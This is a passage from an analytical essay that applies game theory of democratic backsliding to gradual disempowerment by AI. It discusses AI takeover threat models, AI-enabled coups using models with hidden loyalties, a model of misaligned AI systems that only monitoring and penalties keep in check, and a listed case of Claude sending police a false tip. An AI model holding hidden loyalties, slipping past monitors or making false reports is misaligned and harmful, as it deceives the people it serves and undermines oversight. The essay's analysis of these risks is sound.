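Later work has broadly confirmed that voters care about democracy to a limited extent. *When Are Democracies at Risk of Democratic Decline?* (Scoggins 2022) combined experiments of this kind and found that respondents reliably punish undemocratic behaviour on average, though an important subset of contests differs from that average. In a podcast interview, Democracy Paradox's *Milan Svolik Asks* (2026), Svolik said he had run his experiments in about 20 countries. He had found hardly any countries, or sizeable groups within them, where voters on average were indifferent to undemocratic behaviour or rewarded it.

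Some voters excuse violations because they expect worse from the other side. In *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, Braley and colleagues present evidence that people support leaders who undermine democracy partly because they believe their opponents will do so first. This belief would undo Weingast's trigger strategy, which works only if each group expects the other to defend it in return. The podcast's host cited California, where voters approved a redrawn electoral map favouring one party on the grounds that other states were doing the same. Svolik replied that almost everyone says they hate gerrymandering, so in his view these voters knew what they were approving.

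### Do people see the violation at all?

Researchers disagree about whether voters generally know that they are approving a violation. Krishnarajan (2022) argued in *Rationalizing Democracy* that many avoid choosing between democracy and the policies they prefer by persuading themselves that their side has done nothing undemocratic.

In his main experiment, about 3,300 Americans read short descriptions of something an unnamed senator had done or proposed. The conduct served a left-wing or a right-wing cause and was either ordinary or undemocratic. In one ordinary version, the senator hosted a dinner for an interest group, and in the undemocratic version he also traded political influence for the group's money. Respondents rated how the conduct affected American democracy. Among left-wing respondents, 62 percent rated the undemocratic conduct as highly undemocratic when it served a right-wing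 cause, but only 36 percent did when it served a left-wing one. Among right-wing respondents, 51 percent did when it served a left-wing cause and 27 percent when it served a right-wing one.

People also saw violations where there were none. Nearly half of each camp said ordinary conduct by the other side made the country "much less democratic". Krishnarajan estimates that 66 percent of respondents rated a violation by their own side as no worse for democracy than ordinary conduct by their opponents. Such citizens would fail to challenge some real violations and would challenge some imaginary ones, which makes each side's warnings less credible to the other.

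Svolik bases his contrary view on a check he runs before his experiments. He asks respondents to rate practices from unnamed foreign countries, such as a prime minister proposing to prosecute a journalist who accused him of corruption. Some respondents call this undemocratic and, 15 minutes later, vote for a candidate at home who proposes the same thing. Svolik concludes that most people who make such choices do so knowingly.

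But the check shows only that respondents know the rule when a stranger breaks it. They may see the same act differently when their own candidate commits it, which is what Krishnarajan measured. Both could therefore be right. The difference matters for designing a bright line because more precise wording will not change the minds of voters who knowingly accept a violation, but it might sway those who rationalise one if it left them less room for excuses.

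One of Krishnarajan's results suggests that clarity may not help much. He compared minor transgressions, such as excluding certain media outlets from a press conference, with sweeping proposals to restrict protests or bar people from running for office. The partisan gap was larger for the sweeping proposals, and he suggests that people polarise more when a violation is clearer. But the sweeping proposals were also more serious and would have changed policy more, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of clarity. A fairer test would keep the offence the same and vary only how precisely the rule defined it beforehand.

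Krishnarajan repeated the central part of the experiment with more than 28,000 people in 22 democracies. He found rationalisation everywhere, but less of it in old, well-functioning democracies than in troubled ones. Old democracies are not necessarily better defended, though, because people can recognise a violation and still do nothing about it. In *When democratic experience distorts democracy*, Frederiksen reports from data on 43 countries that citizens punish governments for violating democratic principles in young democracies but not in old ones.

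### How small steps defeat resistance

Suppose partisanship is no obstacle and both groups of citizens see everything clearly. In the game above, a transgression lowers its victim's payoff by 6, and challenging the leader lowers the challenger's by 1. A leader who wants to take all 6 from each group can divide it into twelve steps of 0.5.

Neither group has a reason to resist a single step for its own sake, because even a successful challenge would mean giving up 1 to avoid losing 0.5. If both groups judge every step this way, each loses 6 in total, even though each decision was correct for that step alone. But if a joint challenge to the first step would end the whole series, each group would give up 1 to avoid losing 6, and almost all of that 6 would come from later steps.

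The table assumes that a joint challenge cancels the current step and all later ones but does not recover earlier losses. The last column shows how confident a group must be that the other will join for a challenge to be worthwhile.

| Step | Loss that a joint challenge would prevent | Gain after paying the cost | Chance of support needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 17% |
| 4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 22% |
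| 7 | 3 | 2 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 12 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Never worthwhile |

Waiting therefore makes resistance harder to justify. A group that would have acted on a one-in-six chance of support at the start needs a two-in-three chance by step 10. By the end, when the full extent of the loss is obvious, resisting is no longer worthwhile.

The groups also have to choose the same step. Suppose each privately picks one of the twelve at random as its trigger and can challenge only once. At the first step, the chance that the other group has also picked it is one in twelve, half of the one in six that a challenge requires. Later steps are no better. When six remain, the chance of a match is one in six and the required chance is one in three. Even if both groups are equally determined to resist, each would do better to stay quiet, because neither knows when the other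 will act. If they had agreed beforehand to act at step 3, each would expect the other's support and would gain 4 from the challenge.

They may also doubt that the first step is part of a series. A group that is certain of support should challenge that step even if it sees only a 10 percent chance that the other eleven will follow. If it sees a 50 percent chance that the other group will join, it should challenge only if it puts the chance of the other steps following above 27 percent. With a 25 percent chance of support, that threshold rises to about 64 percent. Doubt about the leader's plans and doubt about allies therefore compound, and a leader can increase both by presenting each step as routine.

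The example depends on the cost of resistance staying at 1 however small the step. If challenging a step one-twelfth the size cost one-twelfth as much, the leader would gain nothing by dividing the transgression. People can sometimes resist a minor measure with less sacrifice, by signing a petition instead of going on strike. But a worker sacked for striking loses the same job whether the grievance was large or small, and a union spends much the same effort organising the strike.

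Real steps are also harder to recognise than a loss of 0.5. Graham and Svolik note that governments tend to use measures that are at least ostensibly legal, reinforce one another, and each have some respectable defence. Supporters of strict voter identification laws, for example, say the laws prevent fraud. People can see the effect on fair competition only by considering the measures together.

Voters also face a timing problem because they can punish a government only at the next election. Jacob (2024) studied this in *Citizens as a democratic safeguard?* because politicians in countries such as Türkiye, Hungary and Poland had eroded democratic institutions and kept much of their support. In a survey experiment in Poland that simulated the order of events, people strongly disapproved of attacks on electoral institutions but mostly kept to their earlier vote.

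### Why informed citizens might let a step pass

The twelve-step example treats the leader's supporters and the alternative to him as fixed. Researchers who build formal models of backsliding examine what citizens would get by replacing the leader. In *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, Luo and Przeworski (2023) modelled how a catastrophe can come about through steps that its future victims do not resist in time. The review *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes this model and several others.

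In every period the incumbent can take a step that makes him more likely to stay in office after voters turn against him. Voters care about policy and want to be able to replace a leader when someone better comes along, but they don't value democracy for its own sake. Suppose they want a policy of 0, the incumbent wants 0.3 and the current challenger is an extremist who wants −1. If voters' loss is the square of the policy's distance from 0, they lose 0.09 under the incumbent and 1 under the challenger. Keeping the incumbent reduces their loss by 0.91 now, but he will be harder to remove next time.

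Backsliding can then follow two routes. A popular incumbent takes step after step, and voters keep him because they doubt they will ever want to replace him. An unpopular incumbent expects voters to reject him whatever he does, so entrenching himself is his only chance of staying. Luo and Przeworski (2019) called these routes "populism" and "polarization" in the working-paper version. Democracy can last when citizens find opposing politicians neither very attractive nor very unattractive.

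Voters on both routes see every step, so making the steps more visible would not help them. The polarization route also shows that a threat has to be conditional to work. Weingast's leader respects limits because doing so lets him keep his payoff of 6. A leader who expects to lose power anyway has no such reason, so citizens who want him to stop at a line must convince him that stopping will benefit him.

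Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg relax the assumption that voters know what kind of incumbent they face. In their model, which Grillo and colleagues also review, the incumbent may be an ideologue, who wants more power only to carry out his policies, or a closet autocrat, who also wants power for its own sake. He proposes an institutional reform, and voters then decide whether to keep him.

With the payoffs in the review, voters accept any reform up to 2β/(1 + α), where β is the policy change they want and α is the probability that the incumbent is a closet autocrat rather than an ideologue. This assumes that the proposal itself doesn't reveal which he is. If β is 0.3, voters accept a reform of up to 0.6 when they are sure he is an ideologue, and up to 0.4 when they think the odds are even. A closet autocrat who knows this can propose exactly 0.4, as an ideologue would, and voters discover his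 aims only after they have re-elected him. Voters who want more change will accept a greater risk of this.

A known bright line restricts how far a closet autocrat can go at first, but he can stay just inside it and look like everybody else. Voters could set the limit low enough to distinguish him from an honest reformer, but it would then also prevent the reformer from carrying out the policies they elected him for.

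In Grillo and Prato's model, voters instead judge a policy against what they had come to expect. Suppose voters want a policy of 0 and see the leader start to remove constraints. They now think he is equally likely to impose an extreme policy of 1, for a loss of 1, or a milder one of 0.4, for a loss of 0.16, so their expected loss is 0.58. When he settles for 0.4, they are relieved, although they would have lost nothing if he had left the constraints alone. A fairly moderate leader can therefore gain support by threatening democracy and then partly retreating. This can work better where voters value democracy more, because the threat frightens them more.

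A shifting reference point could also hide a series of small steps, although Grillo and Prato do not model this case. People who compare each year only with the one before would notice a loss of 0.5 every year for twelve years, but not the total loss of 6. A written limit could give them a fixed point of comparison.

Making citizens quicker to react is not always an improvement. Grillo and colleagues describe a model by Michael Miller in which an opposition party, which knows more than the public, can call protests. The party would take office if a protest succeeded, so it is tempted to raise false alarms. This temptation grows as people become readier to respond, and an incumbent who expects protests whether or not he breaks the rules has less reason to follow them. Krishnarajan's respondents, who saw serious violations in their opponents' ordinary conduct, would be easily persuaded by such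 alarms.

### A sudden violation: South Korea in December 2024

In South Korea, by contrast, almost everything happened in a single night. Shortly before 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on live television, accusing the opposition, which controlled parliament, of anti-state activities. At about 11 p.m. a military decree banned all political activity, including that of the National Assembly, and placed the media under military control.

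Police blocked the gates of the Assembly while crowds gathered outside. Lawmakers climbed the fences to get in, and the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, broadcast his climb online. Helicopters began landing troops shortly before midnight, and about half an hour later soldiers broke windows to enter the main building, where staff had piled furniture against the doors. At about 1 a.m. the 190 lawmakers who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to demand an end to martial law. The constitution requires a president to comply with such a vote, and Yoon announced that he would at about 4.30 a.m., six hours after he had declared martial law.

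Citizens had little need to debate what Yoon had done. The constitution reserves martial law for war or a comparable emergency, and citizens could see that there was none. Many older South Koreans remembered the martial law of 1980, when soldiers killed large numbers of civilians in Gwangju. The live broadcast made Yoon's declaration common knowledge. The constitution also specified a response, a vote by a majority of the Assembly's 300 members, so people who wanted to resist knew where to go and what they needed to achieve.

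Speed also mattered for the soldiers and police. *A theory of autocratic transition by government leaders* (Apolte, 2022) models a leader who needs enough judges, commanders and other senior officials to break the law with him. Each must decide without seeing what the others are doing, and risks punishment for following him if the public stops him. Yoon's forces had only a few hours to decide and faced a hostile crowd. The Constitutional Court later attributed the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

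Yoon's own party was much less united against him than the night's vote suggests, since only 18 of its 108 lawmakers took part. On 7 December nearly all the party's lawmakers boycotted the vote on a motion to impeach him, which left it short of the 200 votes it needed. A second motion passed a week later with 204. The opposition held 192 seats, so at least 12 members of his party must have supported it. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him in April 2025, and Lee won the presidential election in June. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection.

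Even so, some of Yoon's supporters stormed a court building in January 2025 after a judge extended his detention, and his party's candidate, who had opposed the impeachment, won about 41 percent of the vote in June. South Koreans never fully agreed that Yoon should be removed. They succeeded because enough people in the right positions acted within hours, before his supporters had settled on a defence of his actions.

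A sudden violation does not always work this way. On 6 January 2021 supporters of Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol in front of television cameras while Congress was certifying his election defeat. The House impeached him a week later, but the Senate fell ten votes short of convicting him. In surveys soon afterwards, Bright Line Watch found deep partisan disagreement about what was wrong with American democracy and how to fix it. Brendan Nyhan, who co-directs the project, said in the Niskanen Center's *How Much Did Trump Undermine U.S. Democracy?* that the country had crossed far more lines than he had thought possible.

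Political scientists often suggest that election fraud is the clearest signal to revolt. Apolte accepts this for long-established democracies but doubts it for countries close to autocracy, where only some of the public may resist fraud while others welcome the suppression of protests. A violation that would be a bright line early in a country's move toward autocracy may therefore no longer be one by the time the government commits it.

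### When people resist small steps

Gradual erosion sometimes meets resistance. A series of steps puts the leader at a disadvantage because it gives his opponents time to organise and several chances to act, and they need to succeed at only one of the twelve steps.

The best-known comparative evidence suggests that oppositions often waste these occasions. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard and Kaufman, 2021) examines sixteen cases from Latin America, Eastern Europe, Africa and the United States. It identifies three causes of backsliding: polarization, the ruler's control of the legislature, and the incremental nature of the abuses, which they say "divide and disorient oppositions". After a government packs a court, for example, one opposition party may want to boycott parliament, another to appeal to the remaining judges, and a third to save its money for the next election.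 Each plan is reasonable but works badly if the other parties pursue different ones. The parties therefore have to agree on how to resist, as well as on which step to resist.

All sixteen countries Haggard and Kaufman studied had experienced backsliding, so the sample cannot show how often people stop a government at an early step. Cases where people succeed early tend to go unrecorded because little happens afterwards. The study explains how small steps can defeat an opposition, but not how often they do.

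Both outcomes occurred in Israel within one year. In January 2023 its government announced a package of laws that would weaken the Supreme Court. Because the measures arrived together, opponents could object to the whole plan, and large weekly protests began. In late March Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu dismissed his defence minister for urging a halt. Crowds filled the streets that night, unions called a general strike, and by the next evening Netanyahu had suspended the package. In July, despite continued protests, his coalition passed one part separately, a law that stopped courts from overturning government decisions as unreasonable. The Supreme Court struck the law down eight to seven the following January.

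The government had helped its opponents by publishing the whole series in advance, so they knew more steps would follow. The dismissal then gave them a date to act together. When the coalition returned with a single measure, opponents had to persuade others that it was worth another strike.

People who would benefit from a step also occasionally refuse it. The host of Democracy Paradox contrasted California's vote with one in Indiana. In December 2025 Indiana's Senate rejected a congressional map that would have favoured Republicans, although Republicans held 40 of its 50 seats and Trump had pressed them to pass it. More Republicans voted against the map than for it. Each had to vote yes or no, in public, on a practice that, as Svolik says, almost everyone dislikes.

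## Check whether AI-driven loss of influence fits the game

Weingast's game has five conditions: a ruler whom citizens can deter, an act they can place in time, victims distinct from beneficiaries, a challenge that works if enough people join, and a future worth protecting. Models of democratic backsliding meet the first condition even when citizens fail to resist, because each has an incumbent who chooses his steps to get what he wants. Grillo and colleagues avoid the term "democratic erosion" because it suggests a process that happens by itself, whereas every theory they review assumes actors who pursue goals.

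Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, is erosion in that sense. Findings about when citizens can restrain an incumbent do not cover a process that nobody directs, so anyone applying them to one has to check each element of the game separately.

### No single ruler to deter

The leader in the game decides alone whether to transgress, so deterring him is enough to protect the citizens. Fear of a boycott might stop one firm from replacing its accountants with AI, but its competitors would automate anyway, and accountants would lose much the same influence.

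*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms whose decisions to automate hurt one another. Dismissed workers spend less, and most of the spending they cut would have gone to firms other than their old employer. Suppose there are ten firms, and each saves 3 by automating. Each firm that automates also reduces consumer spending by 10, and the loss is spread evenly across all ten. A firm that automates therefore gains 3 and loses 1, whatever the others do. But if all ten automate, each saves 3 and loses 10, so they would all be better off if none did.

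Automating is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is each firm's best choice whatever the others do. So changing what the firms expect of one another would not help, although changing citizens' expectations of one another does help when a leader attacks both groups. If all ten firms promised not to automate, and all believed each other, each would still gain 2 by breaking its promise. *The AI Layoff Trap* concludes that firms could not sustain such an agreement even if negotiating cost them nothing. Workers cannot solve the problem by bargaining with their own employer either, because much of the damage reaches other firms through lost sales.

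A fine of more than 2 would change each firm's choice. Firms cannot credibly impose it on themselves, but a government could, and citizens can pressure a government.

Countries compete as well. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, argues that people who doubt the world can agree to pause AI development should be much more doubtful that it can stop deployment. Nations, firms and individuals would all have to refuse a tool that helps them get ahead.

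The AI systems themselves may not form a single opponent. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a population of AI systems in which those that keep more resources spread faster. Aligned systems leave people a share of their resources, and misaligned ones leave them nothing. Misaligned systems take over unless their expected penalty is at least the share that aligned systems give up. If that share is 20 percent and monitors catch half of the misaligned systems, each one caught must lose at least 40 percent of its resources. The penalties include a developer retiring a system and customers abandoning it.

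Citizens who deter a ruler may never have to carry out their threat, but in Mohseni's population someone has to keep catching and penalising misaligned systems for as long as new ones appear.

### Lawful steps that most people welcome

A government closes a newspaper on a particular day, but people can lose influence to AI without any formal handover. Handing work to AI also usually breaks no rule. Governments could require human oversight of key decisions, but Mowshowitz expects many overseers to become a formality, because they would know that they understood the decisions less well than the AI system did and that they might lose their jobs if they argued with it or slowed it down. A benefits officer might sign every decision in 2035 just as she did in 2025, with no record of when her signature stopped affecting the outcome.

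Even a handover with a clear date may not be a transgression. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI systems reliably served human interests, refusing to hand decisions to them could be a grave mistake. Someone who believes this would welcome a handover that her neighbour considers a violation, so the two might not resist it together even if they agreed on every fact about it.

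The game also has separate victims and beneficiaries, but most people affected by AI will be both. For example, in an economy with ten equally large occupations, AI might take over one each year. Each time, the people in that occupation would lose 6, and everyone else would gain 0.5 from cheaper services. Nine in ten people would gain from each step, so each step would easily win a referendum. After ten years, everyone would have gained 0.5 nine times and lost 6 once, for a net loss of 1.5.

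Under Weingast's trigger strategy, accountants who expect to lose their work in year 7 could defend translators, who lose theirs in year 1, in return for help later. But translators who have already lost their work have nothing more to lose from later steps, and they gain 0.5 from each. After five years, half the population is in this position. Some would probably help the accountants out of solidarity or anger, but against their material interest.

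The result depends heavily on the size of the gains. If each step gave everyone else 0.8 instead of 0.5, they would all finish 1.2 ahead, and few people would call the process a transgression. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. The calculation also leaves out that people may disagree about whether cheaper services make up for having less say in how they are governed.

### What citizens can still withhold

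A joint challenge works only while the ruler needs something that the challengers supply. Mohseni's model makes this need explicit. If the AI has no concern for people, it will accept an agreement that leaves them better off than they were before AI only if

(1 − θ) + γ > x

θ is the AI's independence from people, from 0 to 1, so 1 − θ is the fraction of its output it would lose without them. γ is the loss people could impose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what the AI could produce at full productivity. x is the share of resources people need to be as well off as before.

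Suppose people need a quarter of all resources. If the AI would lose 30 percent of its output without them, its dependence alone meets this condition. If it would lose only 10 percent, people must also be able to destroy more than 15 percent of its output. Once it needs nobody, they must be able to destroy more than 25 percent. A fixed ability to do damage also matters less as AI becomes more productive. Destroying one unit of output removes half of what an AI makes if it produces two units, but only a tenth if it produces ten.

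The model usually treats all AI systems as one party with its own goals, which is a large simplification. Mohseni adds that if AI remains a tool, the other party is whoever controls it. The inequality then describes citizens facing a government or company with its own AI workforce, which is close to Weingast's setting.

The number of people who join a challenge may matter less than who they are. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without an agreement. A group has leverage only if it controls an input nobody else can supply, or if the suppliers act as one. For AI, that input could be chips or data centres. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, a small group that controls such an input stays better off than before AI until the AI is almost independent. Everyone else reaches the point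 of relying on the AI to care about them much earlier.

A strike by ten million office workers might therefore achieve less than one by a few thousand technicians who keep the data centres running. But those technicians would probably be well paid, so like others who benefit from a transgression, they would have a reason to let it pass.

### The power to resist declines

The cost of resistance is the same in every period of Weingast's game. It is also constant in the general model that Grillo and colleagues use to compare theories of backsliding, where an opponent's resistance has a fixed cost and a fixed probability of success. A leader in these models may become harder to remove, but his need for citizens does not decline.

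AI could make citizens less necessary. Mowshowitz doubts that the link between taxes and representation matters as much as Kulveit and colleagues suggest. He gives more weight to people's ability to strike, rebel or not turn up for work. Past dictators could ignore elections, but they still had to keep people alive and able to work and fight. AI workers and soldiers would remove that constraint.

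The numbers in the following table are invented. A successful joint challenge saves each group 6, as in the game. It costs each group 1 at the start, and the cost grows by 25 percent a year as people become easier to replace. The last column shows how confident a group must be that the other will join.

| Year | Cost of a challenge | Gain if both groups join | Chance of support needed |
|---|---|---|---|
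| 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 17% |
| 4 | 2.44 | 3.56 | 41% |
| 6 | 3.81 | 2.19 | 64% |
| 8 | 5.96 | 0.04 | 99% |
| 9 | 7.45 | −1.45 | Never worthwhile |

Resistance is still barely worthwhile in year 8 but no longer is in year 9. This change can happen without anyone committing a transgression between those two years. If someone crossed a bright line in year 9, every citizen might recognise the violation and expect the others to recognise it, but challenging it would still leave them worse off than accepting it.

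This can happen even if the cost of resisting doesn't rise. If a challenge always cost 1, and a joint challenge was certain to succeed at first but became 20 percent less likely to succeed each year, a joint challenge would stop being worthwhile in the same year.

Small steps would bring the date forward. Suppose each group also loses 0.5 of its 6 every year and cannot recover it. In year 5, a challenge means giving up 3.05 to save 3.5. In year 6, it means giving up 3.81 to save only 3, so the last worthwhile year is the fifth instead of the eighth.

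Nobody has measured the growth rate, and the result depends heavily on it. Resistance would be worthwhile until year 18 at 10 percent annual growth, but only until year 4 at 50 percent. Resistance might even become easier for a time, because AI could help people organise, draft legal challenges or find others who share a grievance. The illustration applies only where replacement and surveillance hinder resistance more than AI helps it.

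### Whether to act early

The usual reason for waiting is that people learn more as time passes. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that because AI-driven loss of influence is slow, people will understand it better once it is under way and can then respond more effectively than they could today. On this view, work on the problem can mostly wait, whereas AI takeovers and coups may leave no time to respond once they become apparent.

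The table lets us compare what people learn by waiting with what they lose. Suppose that in year 0 a group sees a 10 percent chance that others would join a challenge. It needs 17 percent, so it should not act yet. By year 4 it needs 41 percent. If experience had raised the chance to 60 percent by then, waiting would have been sensible. If experience had raised it only to 30 percent, the chance would have tripled but still be too low for the group to act. Waiting therefore makes sense only if the chance that others would join catches up with the chance the group needs, which rises as the group loses leverage.

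Declining leverage also weakens the trigger strategy, which works only if groups can return each other's help later. In the illustration, resistance is no longer worthwhile in year 9, so a group that receives help in year 8 cannot return it. The other group thus has no selfish reason to help in year 8. If both groups can foresee this, the promise of future help gives them less reason to help in year 7 too, and the arrangement could unravel well before resistance becomes useless. Uncertainty about when that will happen would slow the unravelling, because each group could still hope that the other would be able to return its help.

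The permanence of the loss has the opposite effect. Someone who expects to lose her influence for good has more to protect than someone who expects to win it back at the next election, so she should be willing to sacrifice more to defend it now.

Promises by the stronger side also become less reliable. Researchers who study war have long observed that a side growing in power cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger, which gives the weaker side a reason to act while it can. Mohseni applies this to AI in a two-period model. After the first period, people can halt the move to more capable and independent AI, and they do so if they expect a worse bargain later. Halting may leave both sides worse off than a fair deal would have, but people have no reason to trust a deal that cannot be guaranteed.

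A binding commitment would solve this problem, and Mohseni argues that it is most likely to work if people secure it while they still have leverage. The same reasoning applies to a bright line. People can agree on a limit and the penalty for crossing it years before anyone approaches that limit. The penalty should not depend on a form of resistance that will no longer work by then, such as a strike by workers the employer no longer needs.

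### Loss of influence through seizures of power

Critics of the gradual disempowerment argument doubt that the process would stay as undirected as Kulveit and colleagues suppose. If people lose influence because someone takes it, much of Weingast's game applies again.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the think tank Forethought, sets out the most direct way this could happen. AI systems that could replace soldiers, police and officials would free a leader from depending on people who might refuse to take part. The paper describes three main dangers. A head of state or company could deploy AI systems loyal to him alone. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that others, perhaps the army, then use. Or a small group could gain exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks.

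A coup of this kind has a leader and a date, and most people would be its victims, so it fits the game far better than many firms automating their accounts departments. But the fit is worst at the point where the challenge has to succeed. In South Korea in 2024, crowds and lawmakers had time to act partly because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. AI systems loyal to the president would have carried out those orders fully. With hidden loyalties, the decisive act would also happen unseen, perhaps during a model's training, and the public would discover it only when the systems obeyed the wrong person. A bright line against seizing power might therefore have to cover preparations for it.

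Power could also concentrate without a coup. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* says it is hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control if they had solved alignment. They would own valuable assets, and truthful AI advisers would warn them of coming threats. The paper's rough guess is that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

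The argument also suggests an answer to the firms' dilemma, because a few actors who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation that would fail in a single round. Suppose the ten firms face their choice every year, and one broken promise would lead all of them to automate from then on. A firm that breaks the promise gains 2 now and loses 7 in every later year, so the promise holds if each firm values next year's payoffs at least about 22 percent as much as this year's. Cooperation would be much harder to sustain among thousands of firms that cannot easily see what the others are doing, and a firm close to bankruptcy might not care about next year at all.

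Successful coordination at the top would not protect everyone else. If a few dozen people can stop competing with one another, they keep their own influence, but other citizens face a small ruling group. Those citizens would at least have an opponent to threaten, if they still had something to withhold.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also gives its best case against its own view. The scenario has around twenty leading AI companies spread over several rival blocs, with hundreds more firms adapting their models. People come to believe whatever justifies the choices that competition rewards, and most prefer AI systems that play down the danger. In that world there is no small group to coordinate or to blame. Whether Weingast's game applies may thus depend on how concentrated the AI industry is, which could change over a few years.

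### Organised resistance

*Why do we need social singularity?* criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that worsens the loss of influence. People also resist changes that harm them. English textile workers known as Luddites destroyed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In its 2023 strike, the Writers Guild of America contested the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than weavers were.

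According to the same article, two opposing blocs would form. Employees, suppliers and others who depend on AI companies would defend the spread of AI, while people who had lost jobs or autonomy would oppose it. This would restore the separation between victims and beneficiaries that the ten-occupation example lacks, and give the victims somebody to organise against. The beneficiaries would also gain money, political allies and a common interest in letting each step pass. The outcome would probably differ between countries, since the European Union, for example, has stronger protections for workers than the United States.

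These historical cases show that people resist, which Kulveit and colleagues' account tends to neglect, but they are weaker evidence that resistance would succeed. Machine-breaking had little lasting effect, and workers gained influence later in the nineteenth century largely because factories still needed them. If AI removed that need, a defeated movement might not be able to gain influence later.

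### Governments as the nearest match

Governments come closest to the ruler in Weingast's game. They can impose the fine that firms cannot impose on themselves, they make decisions on known dates, and elected ones can lose office. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal article about liability for AI agents, answers worries about gradual disempowerment by pointing out that people will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI.

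That describes today's democracies well, but it assumes votes will keep their power, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. The reply is more convincing for the next few elections than for a time when AI supplies most of a state's revenue and staffs its police.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) makes the bolder claim that AI will eventually make authoritarian states, which have no competitive elections, less secure. These states control people by threatening punishment, which may not work on autonomous AI agents, and automation would leave them with more redundant and disaffected citizens. The first point is plausible if such agents spread widely across borders. As for the second, automation would give more people a reason to challenge the ruler, and their anger might bring them into the streets together, as a challenge requires. But he would no longer need their labour, so they might have nothing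 to withhold from him.

A government is still a better target for a bright line than the firms it regulates. Voters can hold a government to a promise not to repeal a particular safeguard, or not to put its police under AI control. Breaking either promise would take an identifiable decision by people who could have decided otherwise. Thousands of companies are too many for voters to hold to a promise not to automate, and a company that kept its promise might go bankrupt.

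## Test real AI events as rallying points

Some decisions about AI have already led people to act together, while others passed with little opposition. Five questions, based on what the game requires, help explain the difference:

1. Was there one datable act? Without one, each person may pick a different moment to resist, as in the twelve-step example.
2. Could outsiders see it? People need to learn of the act soon, and in a way that lets each assume that the others know too.
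3. Did people of different camps call it wrong? Objections from those who stand to gain from the act are the most informative, as they were in Cason and Mui's experiments.
4. Could someone reverse it? There has to be a person or body that could undo the act and might give way under pressure.
5. Was a joint response available? People need something to withhold, such as labour, votes or custom, and a way to withhold it together in time.

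The table applies them to five events and to one change that had no event.

| Event | One datable act? | Visible to outsiders? | Wrong to different camps? | Reversible? | Joint response available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollywood studios reject limits on AI, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes, across unions | Yes, by the studios | Yes, a strike |
| Pentagon punishes Anthropic over its limits, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, by the Pentagon or a court | Partly |
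| Google accepts the Pentagon's terms, 2026 | Yes | Late, through the press | Partly | Yes, by Google | Weak |
| Albania appoints an AI "minister", 2025 | Yes | Yes | No, parties split | Yes, by the prime minister | Not before an election |
| Claude sends police a false tip, 2026 | Yes | Only once Anthropic reported it | Probably | Yes, by Anthropic | No |
| US computer science enrolment falls, 2026 | No | Yes, as a statistic | No | No | No |

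Adding up the answers would be misleading, because a single "no" can be enough to prevent a joint response.

### The Hollywood strikes

In spring 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the screenwriters' union, was negotiating a new contract with the alliance that bargains for the film and television studios. The union wanted better pay and limits on the use of AI to write scripts. The studios rejected the AI proposal and offered annual meetings about technology instead. The union published both positions as the old contract expired, so every writer could see the refusal and know that the others could see it too. About 11,500 writers went on strike the next day and stayed out for 148 days.

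According to WGA's *The AMPTP Playbook Won't Work*, the studios planned to divide the unions by settling with the directors' union once the writers' contract had run out, presenting that deal as the pattern for everyone, and portraying the writers as unreasonable. The directors did settle in June, but the actors, who feared that studios would use AI copies of their faces and voices, began their own strike in July. Because the actors had their own grievance, the studios were in the position of a leader who attacks both groups. Cason and Mui's subjects resisted that kind of attack far more successfully than divide-and-conquer attacks.

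The writers won a contract that bars studios from treating AI output as a writer's work or requiring writers to use AI. Studios must also tell writers when material they give them was generated by AI. The actors won rules on consent and payment for digital copies. The writers' contract left open whether companies may train AI on scripts. In December 2024 the writers' union urged the studios to sue AI companies over such training, and in June 2025 Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney.

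Hollywood does best on the five questions, partly because the unions already existed and their contracts expired on known dates. But the contracts bind only the companies that signed them. If audiences switch from television series to AI-made videos, writers will lose influence over culture even if no company breaks its contract. The contracts also last only a few years, so the unions have to defend the limits at each renewal, with whatever leverage they have left.

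### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had let the US Defense Department use Claude under a contract that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws its timeline from a court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept that term, and it refused on 26 February. In early March he formally declared Anthropic's products a supply chain risk, and the department ordered their removal.

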